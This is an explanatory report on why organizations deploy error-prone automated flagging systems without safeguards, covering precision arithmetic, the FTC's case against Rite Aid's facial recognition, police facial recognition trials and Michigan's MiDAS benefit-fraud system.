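# Why organizations deploy high-error AI systems without reasonable safeguards, and how to tell in advance

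## What makes an automated system high-error, and what counts as a reasonable safeguard?

Shops, benefit agencies and police forces use automated systems to flag people, claims or places for a closer look. Some have been wrong about most of what they flagged, and the organizations running them had done little to test them, check their output or correct their mistakes. The FTC (2023), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in a complaint that facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced more than 900 alerts for a single stored face in five days, across more than 130 stores. The questions are why capable organizations use such systems on real people, and whether anyone could tell beforehand that they were about to.

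A system can be right about nearly everyone it examines and still be wrong about most of the people it accuses. Buyers probably won't guess this unless they do the arithmetic.

### The basic terms

A flag is an automated output that marks a person, a claim or a place as suspicious. In shops with facial recognition, it is usually called a match alert. A flag can mark a single shopper or a few city blocks, as with the crime predictions that the company Geolitica sold to police in Plainfield, New Jersey. The software may have learned from data, as facial recognition does, or it may only apply fixed rules and compare records, as Michigan's MiDAS system did to find unemployment benefit fraud. Error rates are calculated the same way for both kinds of software.

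A false positive is a flag on a person or case that did not warrant one. The number of false positives depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everyone the system examines, and on the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people or cases that get flagged. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate because both seem to measure how often the system is wrong, but the false positive rate is a share of all the innocent people or cases examined, while precision is a share of the flags only.

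Facial recognition software compares each passing face with every face stored on a watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. Any pair that scores above a chosen threshold sets off an alert. The deployer, the organization that uses the system on real people, chooses the threshold, often with advice from the vendor, the company that sells or runs the system. A lower threshold catches more people who are on the watchlist but also flags more people who aren't.

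### A shop with 100,000 visits

A hypothetical shop gets 100,000 visits, 50 of them from people on its watchlist, so the base rate is 1 in 2,000. The system catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other visits.

- Correct alerts: 90% of 50, which is 45.
- False alerts: 0.1% of 99,950, which is about 100.
- Precision: 45 out of 145, or 31%.

A vendor could truthfully call this system 99.9% accurate on innocent shoppers. Staff who act on its alerts will confront the wrong person about two times in three. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d (the share of listed people the system catches) and false positive rate p:

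precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × p)

As a rule of thumb, when the thing sought is rare, flags are wrong more often than right if the false positive rate is higher than the base rate times the detection rate. In the shop, that product is about 1 in 2,200, well below the false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. *WA police facial recognition*, a critique of a police trial by the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, gives a more extreme example with the same false positive rate, in which a crowd of 100,000 contains only one real suspect and an alert has a 99% chance of pointing at an innocent person.

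Two London trials had similar false positive rates but very different precision. At railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, another campaign group. By September the count had passed 500,000 faces, and *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) still reported one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces over six months and also had one false alert, a police figure reported in Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. But the Croydon cameras led to more than 170 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's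 *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. If each arrest stands for a correct alert, precision was above 99% in Croydon, compared with zero at the stations on the June figures. The simplest explanation is that hardly any wanted people walked past the station cameras, though the cameras may also have missed some.

### What a longer watchlist does

The false positive rate is not a fixed property of the software. Each visitor's face goes up against every face on the list, and every comparison is another chance of a mistake. If one comparison has a chance f of a false match, the chance that it goes right is 1 − f, and the chance that all N comparisons go right is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. So the chance of at least one false alert per innocent visit is

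1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose f is one in a million, which is again an invented figure. With 1,000 stored faces, the formula gives 0.1%, the rate in the shop above, but with 20,000 it gives about 2%. The same 100,000 visits then produce about 1,980 false alerts alongside the 45 correct ones, and precision falls from 31% to about 2%, even though the software hasn't changed.

This assumes that the 19,000 extra faces belong to people who never visit the shop. If they were all local people, and visits by listed people also rose twentyfold, precision would stay near 31%, although about twenty times as many innocent people would still be flagged. Precision falls sharply when the list is full of people from somewhere else, as it is when a chain pools the watchlists of stores in distant cities.

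The formula, which *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) credits to earlier work by John Daugman, is a simplification because it assumes that f is equal for everyone on the list. In practice, the paper points out, false matches are more likely between people of the same sex or ethnic group, so the make-up of the list matters as well as its length. In its experiment with an open-source system, false matches were almost four times as likely between two women as between two men. But when men made up 90% of the list, men were more likely than women to be the victims of a false alert. The paper also found that the calculation somewhat overstates the number of false alerts but predicts the gap between groups very well.

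Other studies, reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), also consistently show that identification gets worse as the stored set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a strong lookalike. Scores for true matches stay about the same, while the highest score for a wrong match rises towards them.

Good current software does much better than the invented figure of one false match per million comparisons. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one product for British policing. The laboratory used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras, most of them about ten times each, among real crowds in London and Cardiff. It compared their faces with 180,000 custody photographs of other people, so any alert on a volunteer had to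 be false. At a threshold of 55, which some live deployments have used, seven of the roughly 4,000 walks set off a false alert. False alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list, so the laboratory expected one in 5,700 walks with 18,000 photographs and one in 57,000 with 1,800. These rates all work out at about one false match per 100 million comparisons.

The table applies the laboratory's rates for an 18,000-face list to the invented shop, with its 100,000 visits and 50 by listed people.

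| Threshold | Listed people caught | False positive rate | Precision in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 28% |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 47% |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 72% |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 would catch three or four more of the 50 but add about 115 false alerts. A manager who hears only about the extra catches will be tempted to lower the threshold.

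These rates are also close to a best case, because the volunteers' reference photographs were well lit, face-on and taken the same day, which helps the detection figures in particular. A shop that enrolls blurry stills from a ceiling camera is unlikely to match them. The seven false alerts came from only three people, so the true false-alert rate could be much higher or lower.

### An error rate of what?

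The Western Australian Police Force ran a trial of live facial recognition that ended in October 2026. Its report, *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, lists 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts, and gives an error rate of 0.00065%. That rate divides the incorrect alerts by all the faces scanned. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 3.1%, nearly five thousand times as much. Both figures are correct, but the first is useful to a passer-by who wants to know the risk of a wrongful stop, while an officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the second. The second is also a strong result, since it means about 97% of the alerts were correct.

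*WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports another way to calculate the error rate. The chief executive of Civil Liberties Australia said it will be 50% if courts fail to convict half of the 122 people arrested. This is a weak measure of the software because a court may acquit someone the camera recognized correctly, and the calculation leaves out anyone officers stopped by mistake and let go.

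The choice of denominator matters most when a system does badly. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a "false alert rate" of 0.0003%, again out of all faces scanned. The local news outlet South East Londoner uses nearly the same phrase for a figure that fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, which can only be a share of alerts. So seven in eight of the force's alerts were wrong in 2020, but the error rate per face scanned would still have looked tiny.

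Benefit agencies have further denominators to choose from, because they often learn of mistakes only when someone reopens a case. A hypothetical agency examines 50,000 claims and flags 1,000, 300 of them wrongly. Its error rate is 0.6% of claims and 30% of flags. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged claimants appeal, and 2% of the rightly flagged, there are 60 justified appeals and 14 unjustified ones, so 81% of appealed flags are wrong. An official who divided successful appeals by all flags would report 6%. An error rate is therefore close to meaningless without its denominator. Cases that an agency selects for review can mislead in the same way unless it selects them at random. This caution applies to the well-known figures for MiDAS, which come from cases the state reviewed.

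### When a wrong flag does little harm

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. At 31% precision the shop flags about two innocent people for each correct alert, and at 2% it flags 44. If a bank only texts flagged customers to ask whether a payment was theirs, 44 needless texts may be acceptable to stop one theft. But even two mistakes for each correct alert are too many when a guard ejects people in front of their children.

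How much a wrong match burdens the person flagged depends on how officers check it. According to the Metropolitan Police, officers did not stop four of the ten people whom London's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. But after an earlier wrong match, officers from the same force held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents, South East Londoner reports. Thompson brought a legal challenge over the match.

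The systems to worry about have low precision at the point where a flag starts to harm someone. Better software can reduce the risk, and so can a safeguard that the deployer puts between the flag and its consequence.

### Six safeguards

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an essay that applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, that good benchmark scores are necessary but describe only a component. They do not establish that the whole arrangement of software, staff, incentives and procedures is safe. The shop is an example, because its precision collapsed when somebody lengthened a list. A standard for careful deployment therefore has to assess what the organization does.

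The FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to take "reasonable measures to prevent harm", and five of the six safeguards below correspond to specific failures it alleged. None of the six safeguards requires new technology.

1. An accuracy test on the deployer's own population, with its own cameras or records and its own threshold, before launch. Averages from elsewhere are not enough. In tests of searches on the UK's national police database, Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, so the error a force should expect depends heavily on whom it searches for. Nor need the test be large. By a standard statistical rule, 3,000 independent passes by innocent people without a false alert are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

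2. An assessment of the harm to people wrongly flagged. It should say what staff will do on a flag, what that costs an innocent person and roughly how many such people there will be. Official limits do not settle this. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations, and a system right at that limit would have 31% precision in the invented shop. An average can also pass where one group fails. At a threshold of 50 and a list of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory expected 1 false alert in 1,900 overall but about 1 in 375 for Black women.

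3. Control of input quality. For facial recognition this means rejecting dark, blurred or angled photographs. For a system that matches records, it means checking that the records are current and describe the same person.

4. Trained human review, in which a person checks each flag before it has consequences, knows how such systems fail and has the authority to reject what the machine produced. The Western Australian Police Force told its officers to weigh how alike the two images are, the similarity score and the conditions, and it treats an alert as no ground for arrest by itself.

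5. A record of outcomes, right or wrong, for every flag. Without one nobody can calculate precision after launch, and a system that has gone bad looks the same as one that works.

6. A quick way for people to contest a flag, and for the deployer to correct the entry behind it or halt the system. This goes beyond the FTC's list of five, though the regulator did allege that Rite Aid kept stored faces active after they had caused many false alerts.

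Organizations can meet some of these standards but not others. The Western Australian force said it had a cautious threshold, trained operators, human review of every alert, a report after each deployment and the power to stop one. It also published assessments of the effects on privacy and equality. But as evidence of accuracy before the trial, it cited laboratory tests in Britain and the United States, and its published list of safeguards includes no way for a wrongly flagged person to contest the match.

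## What did Rite Aid leave out when it put facial recognition in its stores?

Rite Aid was an American pharmacy chain that once ran more than 4,000 stores, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). From 2012 to 2020, it used live facial recognition in hundreds of them to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes, the FTC says. Rite Aid had already agreed to settle when the FTC sued in December 2023, so no trial tested the evidence. The case ended with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), in which the company neither admits nor denies the allegations. The FTC's complaint is therefore one side's account, though it draws on Rite Aid's own data and internal documents.

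In announcing the settlement, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. It said they concerned a pilot in "a limited number of stores", which it had ended more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The FTC describes a small pilot that Rite Aid then expanded, and alleges that the company stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. According to the complaint, the 130-odd stores that received alerts for a single face in five days were a majority of those with the technology, so at most about 280 stores had it. That is a small part of a chain of thousands, but it is a lot of stores for a pilot, especially one that ran for seven years.

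### From a photograph to a confrontation

Rite Aid first added a person's picture to its watchlist, a step it called enrollment. Most of the people enrolled were suspected of stealing or trying to steal from a store, though some entries came from police notices. Staff used security camera stills and phone photos of people, and sometimes photographed a driver's license or a video monitor. An entry could also include a name, a year of birth and a note of the alleged conduct. According to the FTC, Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". It enrolled at least tens of thousands of people and generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

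Cameras tried to capture the face of everyone who entered or moved through a store. The system sent an alert to employees' work phones when a match's similarity score (which the complaint calls a confidence score) passed the threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors.

Alerts usually showed employees the stored picture, the new picture and an instruction, but not the match score. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Other instructions were to observe the person and provide customer service, or to escort a pharmacy patient to the counter. The most serious told staff to call 911 and report a potentially violent person. Staff were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct, so whether a customer left with their medicine could depend on how an employee compared two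 pictures on a phone.

### How many alerts were wrong?

Nobody knows what share of Rite Aid's alerts were false. The FTC gives no overall figure, and the company could not have calculated one, because staff left about two thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome between December 2019 and July 2020. They did record thousands of false positives in those months. Much of the FTC's other evidence concerns where alerts occurred. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the face. More than 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same enrolled face at a distant store that one person could hardly have set off both. One face enrolled in Los Angeles produced over 30 alerts in New York and Philadelphia, each within a day of an alert in California.

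A single bad entry could cause a large share of the chain's alerts. Staff in the Bronx enrolled a photograph in May 2020, and by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match". The photograph was one of tens of thousands, yet it accounted for nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts in that period, which implies a total of a little over 20,000.

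The FTC presumably chose its most striking examples. Some shoppers travel, so an alert at a distant store is not always false. Employees may also be more likely to record an obvious mistake than a routine match. The figures are good evidence that thousands of alerts were wrong, but they aren't enough to establish that most were.

One apparent cause of the false matches was that Rite Aid stores as far apart as New York and Los Angeles checked customers against each other's suspects. This lengthened the watchlist with people who would almost never come in.

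### Who was most exposed?

Rite Aid prioritized stores in what it called "urban" areas and along public transport routes for facial recognition. The FTC says white people were the largest group in the areas around about 80% of Rite Aid's stores, but only about 40% of the stores with facial recognition. By those figures, a store in an area where white people were not the largest group was about six times as likely to have the technology as a store elsewhere. Rite Aid may have chosen these stores for ordinary commercial reasons, such as where thefts occurred. The FTC's complaint is that the company never considered which customers the system's mistakes would affect.

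Alerts may also have been less reliable in some of these places. Those in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. The same was true of alerts for entries with typically feminine names, although most entries had no name. The FTC told the press that the technology was more likely to generate false positives in Black and Asian communities. The complaint supports this only indirectly, through the scores, and gives no figure for the size of the gap. Poor lighting or worse cameras in those stores could also have lowered the scores, but the risk to customers would have been the same.

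In one incident, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before noticing the mistake. Rite Aid investigated but did not change its policies in response, according to the FTC. In another incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Her mother told the company she had missed work because the girl was so distraught.

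### The missing safeguards

The allegations concern all six safeguards of careful deployment. Rite Aid never attempted some of them, and for others it wrote a sensible rule but did not enforce it.

Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy. The FTC says that the company did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the product. The vendor's contract offered "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of its facial recognition and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Some alerts repeated the warning and added that the user bore the entire risk. Such a disclaimer is meant to limit the vendor's liability and does not prove that the product works badly, but it left Rite Aid to request evidence of accuracy or produce its own.

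Rite Aid tried the system in a small number of stores before expanding but did not measure how often it produced false alerts, though the pilot was an obvious opportunity to do so. Without that count, a pilot can show that the system catches some thieves but not how many innocent customers it flags. A New Zealand supermarket group did count misidentifications in its own later trial. Rite Aid had already experienced false alerts when it changed vendors, but it still obtained no test results before the second pilot or the full launch. Each alert from the second vendor's system carried the label "PROBABLE match" and advice to use discretion.

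Rite Aid also did not assess the harm to customers. After the first pilot, an internal presentation argued for expansion and listed a single risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance", which is a risk to the company. The risks to customers were easy to foresee, because Rite Aid itself had written the instructions to eject people and call the police. Rite Aid told employees not to reveal the technology to customers or the media, which in a way addressed the risk it had listed.

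Rite Aid did have a detailed policy on image quality. Stored pictures were supposed to have even lighting and show both ears, with glasses off and a neutral expression. The first vendor had warned that without good photographs "an enrollment is not useful". Yet one employee told a vendor that most of the images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate. The cameras did not adjust to changes in daylight, and many of the incidents happened at night, when the pictures were worst. An executive told a vendor that one picture uploaded earlier the same day, in an entry with an instruction to contact the police, had already caused "dozens of false alerts". In an internal presentation, Rite Aid praised good photographs for raising the "number of hits".

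Rite Aid also largely failed to enforce its rules for the staff who checked alerts. Employees were supposed to get one or two hours of training, but in nearly all cases Rite Aid neither verified that they had completed it nor obtained a record of it. The training materials covered how to use the websites and apps and how to add faces, but they barely mentioned false alerts, if at all, and did not teach employees how to compare two faces. Some employees used the system without authorization or training. Because alerts generally omitted the confidence score, staff could not tell a strong match from one that had only just passed the threshold.

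Before asking someone to leave, employees were supposed to call out the name in the entry, a simple check that could have prevented many mistakes. But by July 2020 most entries had no name, and employees recorded thousands of occasions when they asked someone to leave based on a nameless entry. Rite Aid did not require them to check identification instead. Even when the instructions in an alert were only to observe the person or provide customer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

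The first vendor's product had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second vendor's product did, and company policy required staff to record this for every alert, but Rite Aid did not enforce the policy. Rite Aid also left entries like the Bronx photograph active. Secrecy made errors harder to correct, because customers who did not know that a camera had flagged them could hardly dispute the match. Some complained anyway, and several said they suspected racial profiling.

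If the allegations are right, ignorance cannot explain all of these omissions, because the company's own rules on photographs, training and record-keeping show that it knew much of what careful use required. The FTC found a similar gap between policy and practice in Rite Aid's data security, which had been under an FTC order since 2010. Company policy required written security checks of vendors, but staff often did them by phone and kept no supporting documents. By January 2020, while the face-matching system was still running, an outside assessor had warned that Rite Aid was failing to reassess its vendors periodically. These data-security lapses had no direct effect on the accuracy of matches, but someone could have learned from them something about how the company handled vendors.

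### Why the FTC called it unfair

US law bans unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

The FTC had plenty of evidence of injury, including searches, public accusations, calls to the police and customers who left without medicine. Shoppers also had little chance to avoid these harms, since Rite Aid did not tell them about the cameras. The complaint is weakest on the system's benefits. The FTC asserts in one sentence that they do not outweigh the harm, and does not estimate how much theft the system prevented. Rite Aid could have contested this at trial but settled, so we don't know how a court would have weighed the benefits against the harm.

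This test sets no maximum error rate. The charge was that Rite Aid had used the technology without taking reasonable steps to address the risk of false alerts. A store that used the same software with proper checks might have stayed within the law.

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores, pharmacies and online shops for five years. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania also approved an order requiring the company to delete the photographs and videos within 45 days, along with any algorithms derived from them. The order has eighteen provisions and imposes no fine.

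Most of the detail concerns what the company must do before it uses any other automated biometric system, or returns to facial recognition after the ban. It must:

- test the system before launch and every year, in conditions that closely replicate actual use, and measure differences between demographic groups
- train operators every year, including on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
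- record any finding that an output was wrong, and any action that staff took because of it
- review the watchlist monthly and remove any image linked to two or more wrong outputs
- notify people whom it enrolls or acts against, with exceptions for safety, and investigate their complaints
- stop using the system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate.

The monthly review would have caught the Bronx photograph early if staff had recorded the bad matches. The order also requires a reasonable basis for adding each person to the list, which conflicts with pushing for as many enrollments as possible.

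### What became of the ban

The new FTC order took effect in March 2024, so the five-year ban should run until about March 2029, and most of the other duties until 2044. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled, emerged in August 2024, and filed again in May 2025. The FTC said then that it was "taking steps" to make sure the company complied with the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rite Aid Sale of Customer Health Data Looms as Security Concern* (2025). Bacon (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* that the last 89 stores closed that autumn, well before the ban was due to end.

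On December 30 a judge closed the bankruptcy cases of both companies named in the FTC order. The *Order Granting Debtors’ Motion for Final Decree* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey, 2025) leaves a trust to handle the remaining claims and does not mention the facial recognition ban.

The ban appears to be formally in force, since the FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, still describes it in the present tense. The FTC can lift such orders, and in December 2025 it set aside one against Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. But no Rite Aid stores remain for the ban to cover. The ban also applies to the company's "successors and assigns", and CVS now runs 63 former Rite Aid locations and has taken over prescription files from 626 pharmacies, The Philadelphia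 Inquirer reports. The order does not specify whether buying some stores or customer files makes a company a successor.

### Facial recognition in shops since Rite Aid

Regulators elsewhere have accepted that shops may use facial recognition, subject to conditions. The main Australian case concerns Bunnings, a hardware chain that used it in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021. Bunnings appealed after the country's Privacy Commissioner ruled against it in November 2024. In early 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled partly for each side. It held that Bunnings could scan faces without consent because the company had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft, according to a note by the law firm Gadens.

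But the tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly notified customers or managed their information openly. The OAIC, the commissioner's office, reports that the tribunal also said the company should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. Rite Aid had lacked a similar assessment, although the Australian ruling dealt with privacy risks and the FTC was mainly concerned with false accusations.

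The commissioner did not appeal, and the OAIC has since updated its guidance for shops, which says the ruling confirms a "high bar" for the technology. But in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, Margarita Vladimirova of Monash University raises the concern that the exception to consent could lead to widespread use in shops and other private spaces. How far it spreads depends largely on how strong the evidence of crime has to be, because many large retailers could probably document some violence and repeated theft.

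Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar position. In April 2025, it said retailers have a legitimate interest in using facial recognition to prevent crime but should consider its use carefully, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*.

That same month, staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff stopped Byron Long, aged 66, wrongly accused him of theft in front of other customers, and told him to leave. They said images from Facewatch, a facial recognition company working for the store, had shown him stealing. The regulator had opened an investigation by February 2026, according to Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*.

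A false accusation of this kind can happen because the software confuses two people, or because it correctly recognizes someone whom staff should never have put on the watchlist. Testing the software's accuracy can reveal only the first problem. To prevent the second, somebody has to check the evidence before adding a person to the list and give that person a way to challenge the entry.

The Rite Aid order bound only that company and its successors. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) describes facial recognition as "virtually unregulated" in Washington state, where Rite Aid once used it in and around Seattle. The FTC could still bring an unfairness case against a shop there, but it brought its case against Rite Aid more than three years after the company switched off the cameras.

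## How did benefit agencies come to accuse tens of thousands of people wrongly?

Rite Aid employees could at least choose not to act on an alert. At Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, from October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could open a fraud case, decide it, set a penalty and start collecting without anyone at the agency reading the file. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people from 2015 to 2019, based on a calculation that could not show they owed it.

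Neither MiDAS nor Robodebt learned from data. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Robodebt compared the records of two government departments and did a division.

### From a discrepancy to a seized tax refund

The agency wrote the decision rules, which it called logic trees, and the software company FAST Enterprises built them into its product. By the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's account, a fully automatic case went like this:

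1. MiDAS compared a claimant's records with what employers had reported and flagged a discrepancy.
2. It issued a questionnaire. Claimants who had opted for electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14.
3. If no reply arrived in time, the rules required a finding that the claimant had deceived the agency on purpose. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also denied any intent.
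4. MiDAS issued the finding, usually at night, and demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then arranged to intercept tax refunds. If that was not enough, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Intent separates fraud from a mistake, and MiDAS had no way to assess it. The form simply had a question for the claimant ("Did you intentionally provide false information"), according to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. It did not state the grounds for suspicion or include a warning that not responding would count as fraud.

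Many people had little chance to answer the agency's questions. MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped claiming. Some questionnaires went to dormant online accounts, and the system failed to send others, vLex reports. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it found her guilty of fraud because she had not replied. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits, which was careless but not evidence of fraud.

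Replying did not always help either. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a separate system that MiDAS could not read, so his answers had no effect until a judge reversed the finding. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes his case, drawing on records that the Detroit Free Press obtained. Grant Bauserman protested on time after the agency demanded $19,910. The agency intercepted his tax refund anyway, then reviewed the information he had sent and declared its findings "null and void", according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

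### Why the agency wanted more fraud findings

Michigan was short of money when it ordered the system. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that unemployment had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion by 2010. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. Carr lists raising revenue among the aims of the new system.

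A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh. It suggested cutting back the answers on the form that let claimants attribute an overpayment to a mistake. But some of its advice would have protected claimants. CSG recommended that the form state the facts behind the suspicion and say that a reply was required, and that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. The agency adopted none of these protections. Even the review CSG proposed would have favored the system, because an examiner who disagreed with it would have needed a manager's approval.

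Fraud findings brought in money, so the agency's finances gave nobody watching them a reason to stop. The state fund that receives the penalties grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* reports that by late 2016 the fund held about $155 million, and the legislature had just taken $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. The growth is measured from 2011, two years before MiDAS went live, so the system may not account for all of it. The growth also doesn't prove that anyone designed the rules to raise money.

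### How many of the findings were wrong?

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a 2016 state review of 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. The state reversed 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Carr and others have since used 93% as the error rate of the whole system, but people also cite several other figures, which measure different things.

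| Fraud findings examined | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|
| First state review: 22,427 decided by the computer alone | 93% |
| Final state review: 40,195 decided by the computer alone | 85% |
| Final state review: 22,589 that the computer referred to an investigator | 44% |
| State audit: fraud cases that reached a judge | 92% |
| Agency staff: 7,328 cases withdrawn from the queue for a judge | 92% |

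The final review is the best guide because it covered every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 automatic findings and 70% of all 62,784 cases. If the 40,195 include all 22,427 cases from the first review, the state reversed about 74% of the rest. The first batch was therefore worse than average, and 85% is the better figure for automatic findings, which puts their precision at about 15%.

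Appeals had settled another 4,955 cases, bringing the total to about 67,700 fraud findings against roughly 50,000 people. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* reports that judges upheld 8% of the fraud cases and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. Only about 7% of the findings ended in an appeal decision, so the audit's figure can't be applied to people who did not appeal. The agency also lost most appeals that did not involve fraud, with the same judges siding with it in only 21% of those cases.

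A second 8% figure has added to the confusion. In 2015 the agency took thousands of cases back from the judges' backlog, and its own staff confirmed fraud in 582 of the first 7,328 they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). The agency cleared Terri Sims, who had collected $6,800 and faced a demand for $27,000, but it was still trying to recover the $6,800.

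Her case illustrates what a reversal means. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. The agency was describing its own mistakes, and its description doesn't fit Bauserman, who was entitled to everything he received. If the description is broadly right, MiDAS was much better at detecting overpayments than fraud. But the penalty depended on the fraud finding, so the error rate for fraud was the one that mattered to the people accused.

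The lower figure for cases with an investigator suggests that staff caught some mistakes, though the agency may also have referred stronger cases to them. But 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. Staff often applied the same logic trees as the computer, including the rule that silence meant guilt. When FAST and CSG argued in court that people had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases, the judge replied that this missed the point because the rules dictated the result either way.

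### Sixteen months of warnings

Judges who heard appeals identified the problem early. On April 29, 2014, one threw out a finding, blaming "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The claimant, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported that he had quit his job, but he did so before MiDAS launched, and his report was apparently lost in the move from the agency's old computer. In July, another judge wrote that MiDAS could not read the information claimants had supplied. Government Technology reports that CSG told the agency in May that documents behind the converted cases were often missing, and in September that the scanning software was "not fully integrated with MiDAS".

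The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. By then the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases. Another audit the next spring found that the agency still needed to tell people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

The reforms that followed are close to a list of what had been missing. In a federal settlement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports, the agency committed to:

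- have trained staff review all potential fraud cases
- send findings by post as well as email
- get wage records that show what someone earned in a particular week
- hold off collecting while an appeal is pending.

The agency said it had been doing these things since 2015. A new state law also barred fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified.

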